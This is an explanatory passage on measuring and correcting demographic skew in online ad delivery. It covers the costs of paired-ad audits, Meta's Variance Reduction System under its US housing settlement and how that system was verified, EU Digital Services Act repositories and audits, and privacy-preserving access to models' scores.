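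The gap is a fraction, so five percentage points is 0.05. In the audits of education ads, each ad had a $50 budget and an audience of 30,000, and Imana and colleagues take about 2,000 showings as typical for an audience of that size. If $50 buys 2,000 showings, each to a different person, the costs are roughly:

| True gap | Viewers per ad | Cost of both ads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | $20 |
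| 5 points | 1,570 | $80 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | $490 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | $1,960 |

If race is inferred with errors as large as those in the North Carolina example, the measured gap would shrink to about a third of its true size. The tester would then need about nine times as many viewers, which would raise the cost of detecting a one-point gap to nearly $18,000. A full audit also needs many pairs of ads. Ali and colleagues spent a little over $8,500, and the comparisons of job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn used 54 ads at $50 each, or up to $2,700. Such budgets are enough to find large gaps, but not to look for small ones across many jobs, groups and platforms.

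The researchers who tested LinkedIn wrote that they "fail to find skew" there, which does not rule it out. In one audience, the measured gap between the two delivery-driver ads was five points. With about 400 usable impressions per ad, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from two points in the opposite direction to 12 points in the same direction. Giving this confidence interval is more informative than calling the result "insignificant", because an interval from −1 to +1 would also be insignificant but would be good evidence that the two ads reached nearly the same mix of people.

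Even a precise result of no gap would apply only to that pair of ads. If a platform showed both driving jobs to audiences that were 70% men, the test would find no gap, even though women might be missing out on both. A pair with no gender gap may still have a gap by age or race.

Researchers usually choose pairs of ads in which they expect to find skew, such as ads for jobs at employers with very different workforces. This is an efficient way to test whether a platform's delivery can be skewed, but it can't show how common skew is across the platform's ads. Measuring that would take a random sample of ads and the make-up of each one's audience, and only the platform has both.

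## Meta's correction for housing ads and how it was checked

A court settlement required Meta, from 2023, to measure and report who saw each US housing ad with at least 300 impressions. Meta also had to bring those audiences closer to the make-up of the people eligible to see the ads. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) reduces the skew in an audience without identifying the cause.

### The settlement

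The US housing department filed a complaint against Meta in 2018 and charged it with discrimination the following year. Meta chose to have a federal court decide the charge. In June 2022 the government filed a lawsuit and a settlement on the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* describes it as the first lawsuit the US government had brought over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing and housing ads.

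The government challenged Meta's targeting options, its lookalike tool and its ad delivery. It alleged that the delivery algorithms relied partly on protected traits, which would not be implicit bias as defined here, and that they had a disparate impact. Meta denied wrongdoing. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on either allegation.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and had to build VRS. Meta and the government had to agree by the end of 2022 on how much VRS would reduce skew. If they had failed, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have resumed its case. Their agreement in January 2023, after a short extension, kept the settlement in force until 27 June 2026.

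The Fair Housing Act protects seven traits, but the settlement covers skew only by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta said VRS would also balance age, although the agreed targets don't include it. Meta also promised to extend VRS to US job and credit ads, but without legally binding targets.

### How VRS measures an audience

VRS compares two ratios. The eligible ratio is the weighted baseline described earlier, a group's share of all the ad impressions that people who fit the ad's targeting received, here over the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the ad itself. Meta calls the gap between them variance, although it is a measure of skew and not variance in the statistical sense:

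**variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|**

Suppose an apartment ad has these ratios:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 20% | 15% | 55% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 30% | 18% | 45% | 7% |
| Difference | +10 | +3 | −10 | −3 |

Without their signs, the differences add up to 26 points, and half of that is 13. So 13% of the impressions would have to go to people in other groups for the two ratios to match. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression counts twice, once for the group that got too many and once for the group that got too few.

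VRS doesn't adjust an ad's delivery during the first batch of impressions. It measures the variance after that batch and after each later one. In an example from Meta, a batch is 15 impressions, so VRS has 1,000 chances to adjust an ad with 15,000 impressions but only ten for an ad with 150. Smaller batches would allow more adjustments but reveal more about individual viewers. To protect viewers further, Meta adds random noise to the counts, a technique known as differential privacy.

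### How VRS picks viewers without their sex or race

VRS has to move impressions from one group to another without receiving any viewer's sex or race. It receives the viewer's embedding, which comes from a model that Meta trained to predict ad clicks. Timmaraju and colleagues excluded inputs that directly contain protected traits or are derived from them.

A second model, the controller, learns from whole batches which embeddings to favour. Suppose women have seen too little of an ad, and a batch of ten impressions goes to seven women and three men. The reward for the batch is 7 − 3 = 4, with no record of which viewers were women. The controller gives each of the ten embeddings a score and adjusts the scores until they add up to about 4. The scores for a batch with two women and eight men should add up to −6. After many such batches, the scores that fit best are close to +1 for embeddings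 typical of women and −1 for embeddings typical of men.

VRS can therefore work only if people's behaviour carries information about their sex or race, the same property that made Special Ad Audiences fail. Meta accepts that the embeddings probably correlate with these traits, but points out that behaviour also depends on factors such as the time of day and current events.

The controller's decision then changes the ad's value in the auction:

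**total value = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + quality score**

Here "advertiser bid" means the value of one impression. In the first auction example, the warehouse ad was worth 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 for the second viewer and lost to a rival worth 0.22. A multiplier of 1.2 would raise the ad's value to 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23, and it would win. Timmaraju and colleagues set the multiplier high enough to put a housing ad at the top of its auction about 40% of the time. They also tried a version that lowers the bid when the controller does not raise it, which puts the ad at the bottom about 85% of the time.

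Sex and race each have a controller, and VRS raises a bid only if both controllers signal an increase. Suppose an apartment ad has reached too few women and too many Black people. For a Black woman, the sex controller signals an increase but the race controller does not, so VRS leaves the bid unchanged or, in the second version, lowers it.

Measuring the two traits separately can also hide the exclusion of a group. If half of an ad's impressions go to Black men and half to white women, the audience is evenly split by sex and by race, but no Black woman has seen the ad. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide published by the advocacy group Upturn, lists this among the shortcomings of VRS.

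Meta designed VRS to reduce variance whatever its source, including rival bids, sudden changes in traffic and chance. VRS can therefore work without anyone identifying the cause, but it doesn't remove the cause. If a lopsided training log or a misleading embedding produced the skew, the skew would probably return as soon as Meta turned VRS off.

### Meta's results and the agreed targets

Meta's engineers tested VRS on live ads for two weeks. They counted the ads with a variance above 10%, leaving out those with fewer than 300 impressions. The version that only raised bids reduced the share of ads above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for race. The version that also lowered bids reduced that share by 76% for gender and 54% for race. These are relative figures, so if 20% of ads had been over the limit for gender, a 76% reduction would leave about 5%.

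The reductions were larger in simulation, at 92% and 68%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the infrastructure a live system needs and to simulated auctions that did not fully match real ones.

The settlement's targets concern coverage, which is the share of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set them in three stages. The table shows the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the results in Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance:

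| Limit on variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but one in seven of these ads still had a variance above 10% for race. The limits are also fairly loose. If half of an ad's eligible audience are women, 60% of its delivery can go to men without exceeding the 10% limit.

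### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, with the government's consent. For each ad, Guidehouse received Meta's calculated variance and the number of impressions in each group for both the eligible and the actual audience. It recalculated the variance and coverage from the impression counts, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly.

That confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals. If Meta reported that 400 impressions of an ad had gone to women, Guidehouse had no individual records to check the figure against. It also ran no test ads and received no information about costs, as Imana and colleagues point out. The settlement entitled the reviewer to any information necessary to verify compliance and let a judge settle disputes, but the docket shows no sign of such a dispute up to November 2025.

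Guidehouse tested Meta's calculation method on ten days of simulated housing ads. Coverage was sensitive to Meta's sampling of the eligible audience, the added noise and the cutoff for labelling someone's race. The noise can make the delivery of ads with few impressions look more even than it is, because Meta raises negative counts to zero. Guidehouse judged Meta's choices reasonable. It also found that undersized samples and missing data in the real figures could have changed coverage by no more than the margin by which Meta had beaten the targets.

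The race labels are a more serious weakness than that verdict suggests. Meta infers race from surname and ZIP code with a cutoff of 50%, which Guidehouse accepted as standard practice. At that cutoff, about half of the North Carolina voters labelled Black in the test described earlier were not Black. VRS uses such labels to correct an ad's audience, and the result is measured against the targets with them too. An ad could therefore reach the right share of people labelled Black and still be skewed against Black people.

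### The same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test of VRS. They needed to run each ad with and without VRS, so they couldn't use real housing ads, which Meta requires advertisers to declare. Instead, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two public universities, insurance and financial services, and declared one copy of each as a housing ad to switch VRS on.

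Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget with the traffic objective. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Testing six ads three times each for gender and three times each for race gave 36 pairs. The two copies in a pair went to different lists so that they would not bid against each other. As a result, they may have faced different rival bids, which an ordinary paired-ad test avoids.

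Without VRS, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. The variance for gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without VRS.

Only Meta knows the true eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS, which was 42% Black and 55% women. This is somewhat circular, since ads will tend to be close to their own average. But an independent check gave almost the same figures. Of the people on the researchers' lists whom Meta had matched to accounts, about 43% were Black and 55% were women.

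### One system with different settings

Imana and colleagues also declared the hair-product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad, since Meta says it applies VRS to both. They repeated each version with three audiences:

| How they declared the ad | Black share of the audience | Distance from the estimated 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Not declared | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
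| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

The ads had the same picture, text, budget and objective, and the same named system was supposed to correct the audience for each. It removed nearly all of the skew from the "housing" ad but only a little from the others. Meta's removal of sensitive inputs can't explain the difference, because that policy also covers job and credit ads.

The researchers conclude that Meta tolerates more variance, or corrects a smaller share of ads, where the settlement does not bind it. That is the most likely explanation, but a smaller bid multiplier would look the same to outsiders, since only Meta can see the settings. They also tested only one ad this way, and it was not for a job or a loan. Even so, the warehouse company can't assume that its job ad gets the correction that Guidehouse reviewed just because Meta calls both corrections VRS.

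### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached for the same budget by 9.82% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%.

The warehouse example shows why a more even audience can cost more. If 1,000 showings cost $8 when shown to men and $12 when shown to women, $120 buys 15,000 showings if they all go to men. It buys only 12,000 if half go to women, though women then gain 6,000 showings.

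In four of the six pairs for the hair-product ad, fewer people in both of the compared groups saw the ad with VRS than without it. Baumann and colleagues had seen this levelling down in simulations. In one pair, for example, fewer Black people and fewer white people saw the ad, although the mix was more even. The settlement does not prevent this because it sets no minimum for total impressions. Imana and colleagues recommend adding one, or having Meta share the cost.

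Meta had written that the multipliers VRS adjusts "do not necessarily change how much advertisers pay" for an ad. That may be true of a single impression, whose price also depends on rival bids. But a landlord whose budget reaches a tenth fewer people pays more for each person reached, and Meta does not report what VRS changed.

### What the targets count

The targets count impressions, not people. If a platform shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half of the impressions go to women. If the eligible audience is also half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman saw the ad. Imana and colleagues would instead count the people reached. They don't report that VRS repeatedly shows ads to the same few people, so this is a flaw in the measure more than a finding about Meta.

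Another objection is that an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards the targets as an ad with a million. Meta could meet the targets by correcting small campaigns without correcting the largest ones. To see how much that might matter, the researchers looked at about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. For race, 19% of ads can exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with 19% if Meta chose them at random.

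No evidence shows that Meta exempts large campaigns, and some suggests that it doesn't. Coverage for sex at the 10% limit was 93.7% among all ads with at least 300 impressions and 95.1% among those with more than 1,000, so coverage was lower for smaller ads. This fits Meta's point that VRS has more chances to correct a large ad. But the figures don't separate an ad with 2,000 impressions from one with two million. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for different campaign sizes, which would settle the question.

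Meta has doubts about the baseline too, because an even audience may not be what people want if one group is much less interested in an ad. The corrected ad may also displace another that would have been more useful to them. Meta warns that advertisers may move to other platforms if only one limits its delivery in this way.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then compared VRS with a much simpler method. They divided $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a single $20 campaign with VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. One possible reason is that Meta could still look for the people who were cheapest to reach within each group.

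The result shows that VRS costs more than it has to, but the researchers did not run an uncorrected ad alongside the split campaigns, so it doesn't show whether an even audience costs more than an uncorrected one. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal audiences. The state agency spent the same on men and women and still reached more men.

Housing advertisers can't split their budgets this way because Meta does not let them target by sex or race. Meta could do it for them, but it would have to assign each person to a group and set budgets by race, which VRS was designed to avoid. Doing so could also expose Meta to claims of disparate treatment. Imana and colleagues present the method as evidence that better corrections exist, not as a finished replacement.

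### After June 2026

The settlement and the supervision of Meta under it were due to end on 27 June 2026 unless the parties or the court changed the date. The settlement did not require Meta to keep running VRS afterwards. The government promised not to sue over the same allegations while the settlement was in force.

Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced whether supervision ended on time or whether VRS still runs. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case dates from January 2025 and lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November 2025, with no court filing since January 2023. Outsiders could look for an answer by repeating the hair-product test on three audiences, with and without the housing label, which would cost about $120.

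## Access to the data and models behind ad delivery

Guidehouse had access to figures that advertisers don't, but it could confirm only that Meta's calculations were correct. An auditor investigating why an ad reaches more men than women needs different information, and the kind needed depends on the suspected cause.

### Matching access to the cause

| What the auditor gets | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
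|---|---|---|
| Delivery counts by group, for each ad and its eligible audience | How large and how common is the skew? | Every possible cause |
| Logged predictions and bids for each auction | Did the model or the rival bids keep the ad from women? | Whether the predictions are right |
| The training label | Does the model predict what the advertiser wants? | How well it predicts it |
| The features and training log | How much evidence does the model have about women, and which inputs are proxies for sex? | Whether any of this changed the audience |
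| Retraining with one element changed | How much does that element contribute? | The effect of anything left unchanged |

Logged predictions let an auditor distinguish the effect of the model's estimates from the effect of competing bids. Suppose the warehouse ad loses most of its auctions for women, whose estimated click rate is 1%, compared with 2% for men. The auditor can recalculate those auctions with the women's estimates raised to 2%. If the ad would then have won, the low estimates kept it from women, but if it would still have lost, the rival bids were high enough to beat it even at the men's rate.

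An auditor would need records of applications as well as clicks to check whether clicks are a suitable label, just as Obermeyer and colleagues needed records of illness as well as cost.

Neither check would distinguish the earlier three platforms, whose identical estimates of 1% for women came from a lopsided log, a misleading picture embedding and an accurate model. For that, the auditor needs responses from people the model didn't select, and then the ability to retrain. Suppose each platform shows the ad to 2,000 women chosen at random:

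| | Lopsided log | Misleading embedding | Accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's clicks from the 2,000 showings | About 40 | About 40 | About 20 |
| Estimate after retraining with those showings | About 2% | Still near 1% | About 1% |
| Estimate after retraining on the old log without the picture | About 1% | About 2% | About 1% |

The clicks show which model is accurate, and retraining distinguishes between the other two. This assumes that the second model relies so heavily on the picture that 2,000 showings barely change its estimate. Deleting men's records until the log is balanced would not work, because the estimate for women would still be based on one click from 100 showings.

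Copies of a model trained on the same data can differ by chance, so an auditor would need to train several copies of each version to distinguish the effect of a change from that variation. With a model as large as Meta's, only the platform could realistically do this.

### Public ad repositories in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some of this access. Its strictest rules cover services that at least a tenth of the EU's population use each month, including those of Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. These companies must publish a repository of ads, undergo independent audits, give researchers data and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, in *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

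TikTok's repository shows what the first of these duties can provide. After the Commission preliminarily found that the repository broke the rules, TikTok made binding commitments in December 2025. It promised to show each ad in full, along with the advertiser's targeting criteria and a breakdown of the people reached by gender, age group and country, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*. The commitments last five years, and TikTok had up to 12 months to carry them out.

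Such a repository could help to show how common skew is, which paired-ad tests can't. A researcher could collect every job ad that targeted all adults in one country and compare the warehouse ads with the rest. If women made up 35% of the people the warehouse ads reached and 50% of the people the other job ads reached, the gap would not depend on which pairs a researcher had chosen to test. But the promised data don't include race. They also leave out bids, objectives, predictions and the make-up of the eligible audience, so the researcher could not say what caused the gap.

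X did not settle, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million in the first non-compliance decision under the Act, partly because its ad repository was not transparent enough and researchers could not rely on having access to it (Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). According to the Portuguese magazine Executive Digest, the Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out (*Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026), which puts the deadline in January 2027.

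On 3 December 2026, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case concerns whether Meta assessed and reduced the risk of scams, not which groups its system shows an ad to.

The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"*, published in October 2026, concludes that the Act has not made it clearer whether large platforms' measures reduce harm from their advertising systems.

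### What the yearly audits checked

In principle, the Act's yearly audits can reveal much more than a public repository, because auditors can inspect a platform's documents and code and interview its staff. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how auditors used this access in the first round of audits, whose reports were published in late 2024. It uses the public reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which the accounting firm EY audited, and on TikTok, which KPMG audited.

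One of the rules they examined bans ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's health, sexual orientation or political opinions. The auditors checked it in three ways:

- **YouTube:** EY checked an "allow list" of targeting options and found none that used sensitive data.
- **Facebook and Instagram:** EY noted that contracts made someone else responsible for the data used in an advertiser's campaign.
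- **TikTok:** KPMG tested whether the system blocked ads that used forbidden keywords.

The allow list covers targeting, but a model can also pick up sensitive traits during ad delivery. Suppose a clinic advertises diabetes care to 100,000 adults, of whom 5,000 have diabetes, using only targeting options on the allow list and selecting no interests. If 60% of the people with diabetes and 3% of everyone else have watched videos about glucose monitors, there are 3,000 viewers with diabetes and 2,850 without. A model that learns to show the ad to those viewers will reach an audience in which 51% have diabetes, compared with 5% of the people targeted.

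Solarova and colleagues likewise argue that all the checks of targeting can confirm that a platform follows an explicit rule, but cannot rule out that its system reaches the forbidden result by other means. To test for inference, EY could have compared the model's predictions for people whose health status was known.

Even a perfect audit of this rule would not detect the skew in the warehouse ad, because the EU's list of sensitive data includes racial or ethnic origin but not sex or age.

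The auditors' conclusions also varied with how openly they admitted the limits of their evidence. KPMG said it could not establish whether TikTok's controls over recommendations had worked throughout the audit period, and reached a negative conclusion. EY reached a positive conclusion about YouTube after saying that users' choices influenced its recommendations, but did not report by how much. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services have different users. A platform can therefore look worse than another because its auditors examined it more closely and reported their doubts.

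Part of the problem is that the auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing. It works best when a control that functions today will still function tomorrow, which can't be assumed for an ad model that trains continuously. Platforms also choose and pay their own auditors. However, Solarova and colleagues could not see the confidential annexes, which may describe more thorough tests, and later rounds of audits may have improved on the first.

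They recommend adding tests with simulated users. In their example, some users give their age as 14 to 17 and others as 18 to 25, and all use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the younger users don't see significantly fewer ads matching their interests than the older ones, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors for advertising, which the Act bans.

That decision rule has a serious flaw because its result depends on the number of accounts. With too few, the difference might not be significant even if the platform had stopped profiling minors, and the auditor would wrongly accuse it. With many, a platform that had only cut back on profiling could pass. Simulated users also behave less naturally than real ones, as Solarova and colleagues acknowledge, so a model may treat them differently.

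### Data for researchers

The Act lets researchers collect data that is already public, and it lets vetted researchers request internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU. Those risks include harm to fundamental rights, so a study of discrimination in job ads could qualify.

Enforcement against X has concerned the simpler kind of access. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had 90 working days to fix its ad repository and its restrictions on researchers' access to public data.

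Vetted access could do more to explain skew, but only if researchers asked for the right records. Counts of the men and women who saw each ad would largely repeat what a good repository contains. With auction logs that include predictions and bids, researchers could separate the model's effect on skew from the effect of competition between advertisers. It isn't clear whether anyone has yet used vetted access to study ad delivery. The audits by Ali, Kaplan, Imana and their colleagues all used ordinary advertiser accounts, and most studied US audiences, which the European law does not cover.

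### Asking the model for its scores

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, proposed a way to give auditors direct access to a model's predictions. They call it platform-supported auditing, and it has four steps:

1. The auditor uploads a trial ad and a separate list of people for each group, such as women and men.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each person, which on Meta would be the estimated action rate. It holds temporary factors such as the time of day constant.
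3. The platform counts how many people in each group fall into each band of scores, adds random noise to the counts and returns them.
4. The auditor compares the groups.

The ad never runs, so rival bids, budgets and differences in who is online can't affect the result. The lists could consist of volunteers who state their own sex, race and qualifications, which would avoid the errors of inferring race from names and addresses. But volunteers may differ from other users, so the platform could instead supply a random sample of users who have shared these traits with it.

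The noise protects people on the lists, because a high score can be revealing. If a model gives someone a high score for an ad about disability insurance, that person may be disabled or caring for someone who is. The protection is differential privacy, which Meta also uses in VRS. It limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any particular result:

**chance with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance without it**

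The same limit applies with the two chances swapped, so at ε = 0.1, including or leaving out one person makes any result at most about 11% more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. The noise typically changes each count by about 1/ε people, which is about one person at ε = 1 and about ten at ε = 0.1.

Imana and colleagues calculated how many people an auditor would need to test whether a job ad's scores are fair to equally qualified people. Their test finds the score band in which the groups' shares differ most and asks whether the gap exceeds a limit α. The number needed from each group is:

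**without noise: (2 / α²) × ln(2gk / δ)**

**with noise: (8 / α²) × ln(3gk / δ)**

Here g is the number of groups, k is the number of score bands and δ is the accepted chance of error. With two groups, 100 bands, a 5% chance of error and a limit of 20 percentage points, the auditor needs 450 people per group without noise. Adding noise for privacy raises this to 1,879, about four times as many, which is still manageable. With noise and a limit of five points, the auditor would need about 30,000 per group.

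Narrow bands can hide a large difference, though. In the earlier example, men's estimates average 1.8% and women's 1.6%. If each band is 0.02 points wide, no band holds more than about 4% of either group, and the largest gap in any band is only about two points. The model would pass easily, although an auction cutoff of 1.7% would show the ad to 69% of the men and 31% of the women. For continuous scores, Imana and colleagues instead compare the share of each group above each possible score, which would reveal the 38-point gap.

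### What the scores would miss

A score gap would show more directly than any paired-ad test that the model itself favours men for the warehouse ad. But the three platforms with the same estimate of 1% for women would all return the same scores, so the scores alone would not explain the estimate. The auditor could resubmit the ad with a different picture, and a smaller gap would suggest that the first picture's embedding contributed to the original gap. To tell whether the estimate was accurate or came from a lopsided log, the auditor would still need data on people's responses.

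A trial ad also has no responses yet, so its scores show how the model treats a new ad, not one with a week of clicks. The scores don't show whether the retrieval model removes the ad before the auction, or how prices, pacing and any later correction such as VRS change the audience. The auditor also can't run unlimited queries. If the platform allows a total ε of 1, ten queries about the same people leave 0.1 for each, and the noise is ten times as large as it would be for a single query.

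A different set of counts could show how often the model is right and wrong for each group. *Access Denied* (2025) found that such counts usually stay reliable after a platform adds noise, even at ε = 0.05 if the sample has more than 5,000 people. This may not hold for ad clicks, which are rare. At a 2% click rate, 5,000 showings produce 100 clicks, and noise of the kind Imana and colleagues use would typically change that count by about 20.

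### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Platforms often cite privacy when they refuse access. Facebook argued that European privacy law limited what it could share with researchers, and it shut down accounts that New York University's Ad Observatory used to study its ads. Adding noise to counts addresses much of this objection when an auditor needs only totals, and it can be more useful than platforms' existing privacy measures. If LinkedIn had added noise to the figures for counties with few viewers instead of hiding them, the 2021 audit of job ads could have used those impressions. The objection is harder to address when an auditor needs detailed histories to look for proxies.

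The trade-secret objection also grows stronger as the auditor asks for more. Scores reveal little about how a model works, and the proposal by Imana and colleagues keeps the code, weights and training data secret. Retraining would require access to all three, but the platform could run the experiments itself and return only the results. Some companies have allowed more access, including Pymetrics, a startup that screens job applicants, which let outside researchers examine its source code and data in 2020. Amazon won a temporary exemption from publishing information about its advertisers in the repository required by the Digital Services Act, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned it, as Peers explains.

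A malicious auditor might use the scores to harm the platform's business, so both the European law and a similar US bill from 2022 would have regulators vet researchers first. A platform could also cheat by giving auditors scores from a fairer model than the one it uses. Imana and colleagues accept that their method depends on the platform's honesty, but argue that legal penalties would discourage cheating, as Volkswagen's punishment for breaking emissions rules might discourage other carmakers.

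Penalties would not prevent honest mistakes. Facebook once accidentally gave researchers faulty data, which undermined their work. An auditor could guard against both problems by running some of the same ads in pairs through an ordinary advertiser account. If the scores did not differ between two ads but one reached far more men, the auditor would have reason to question the scores or to examine the parts of the system the scores don't cover.
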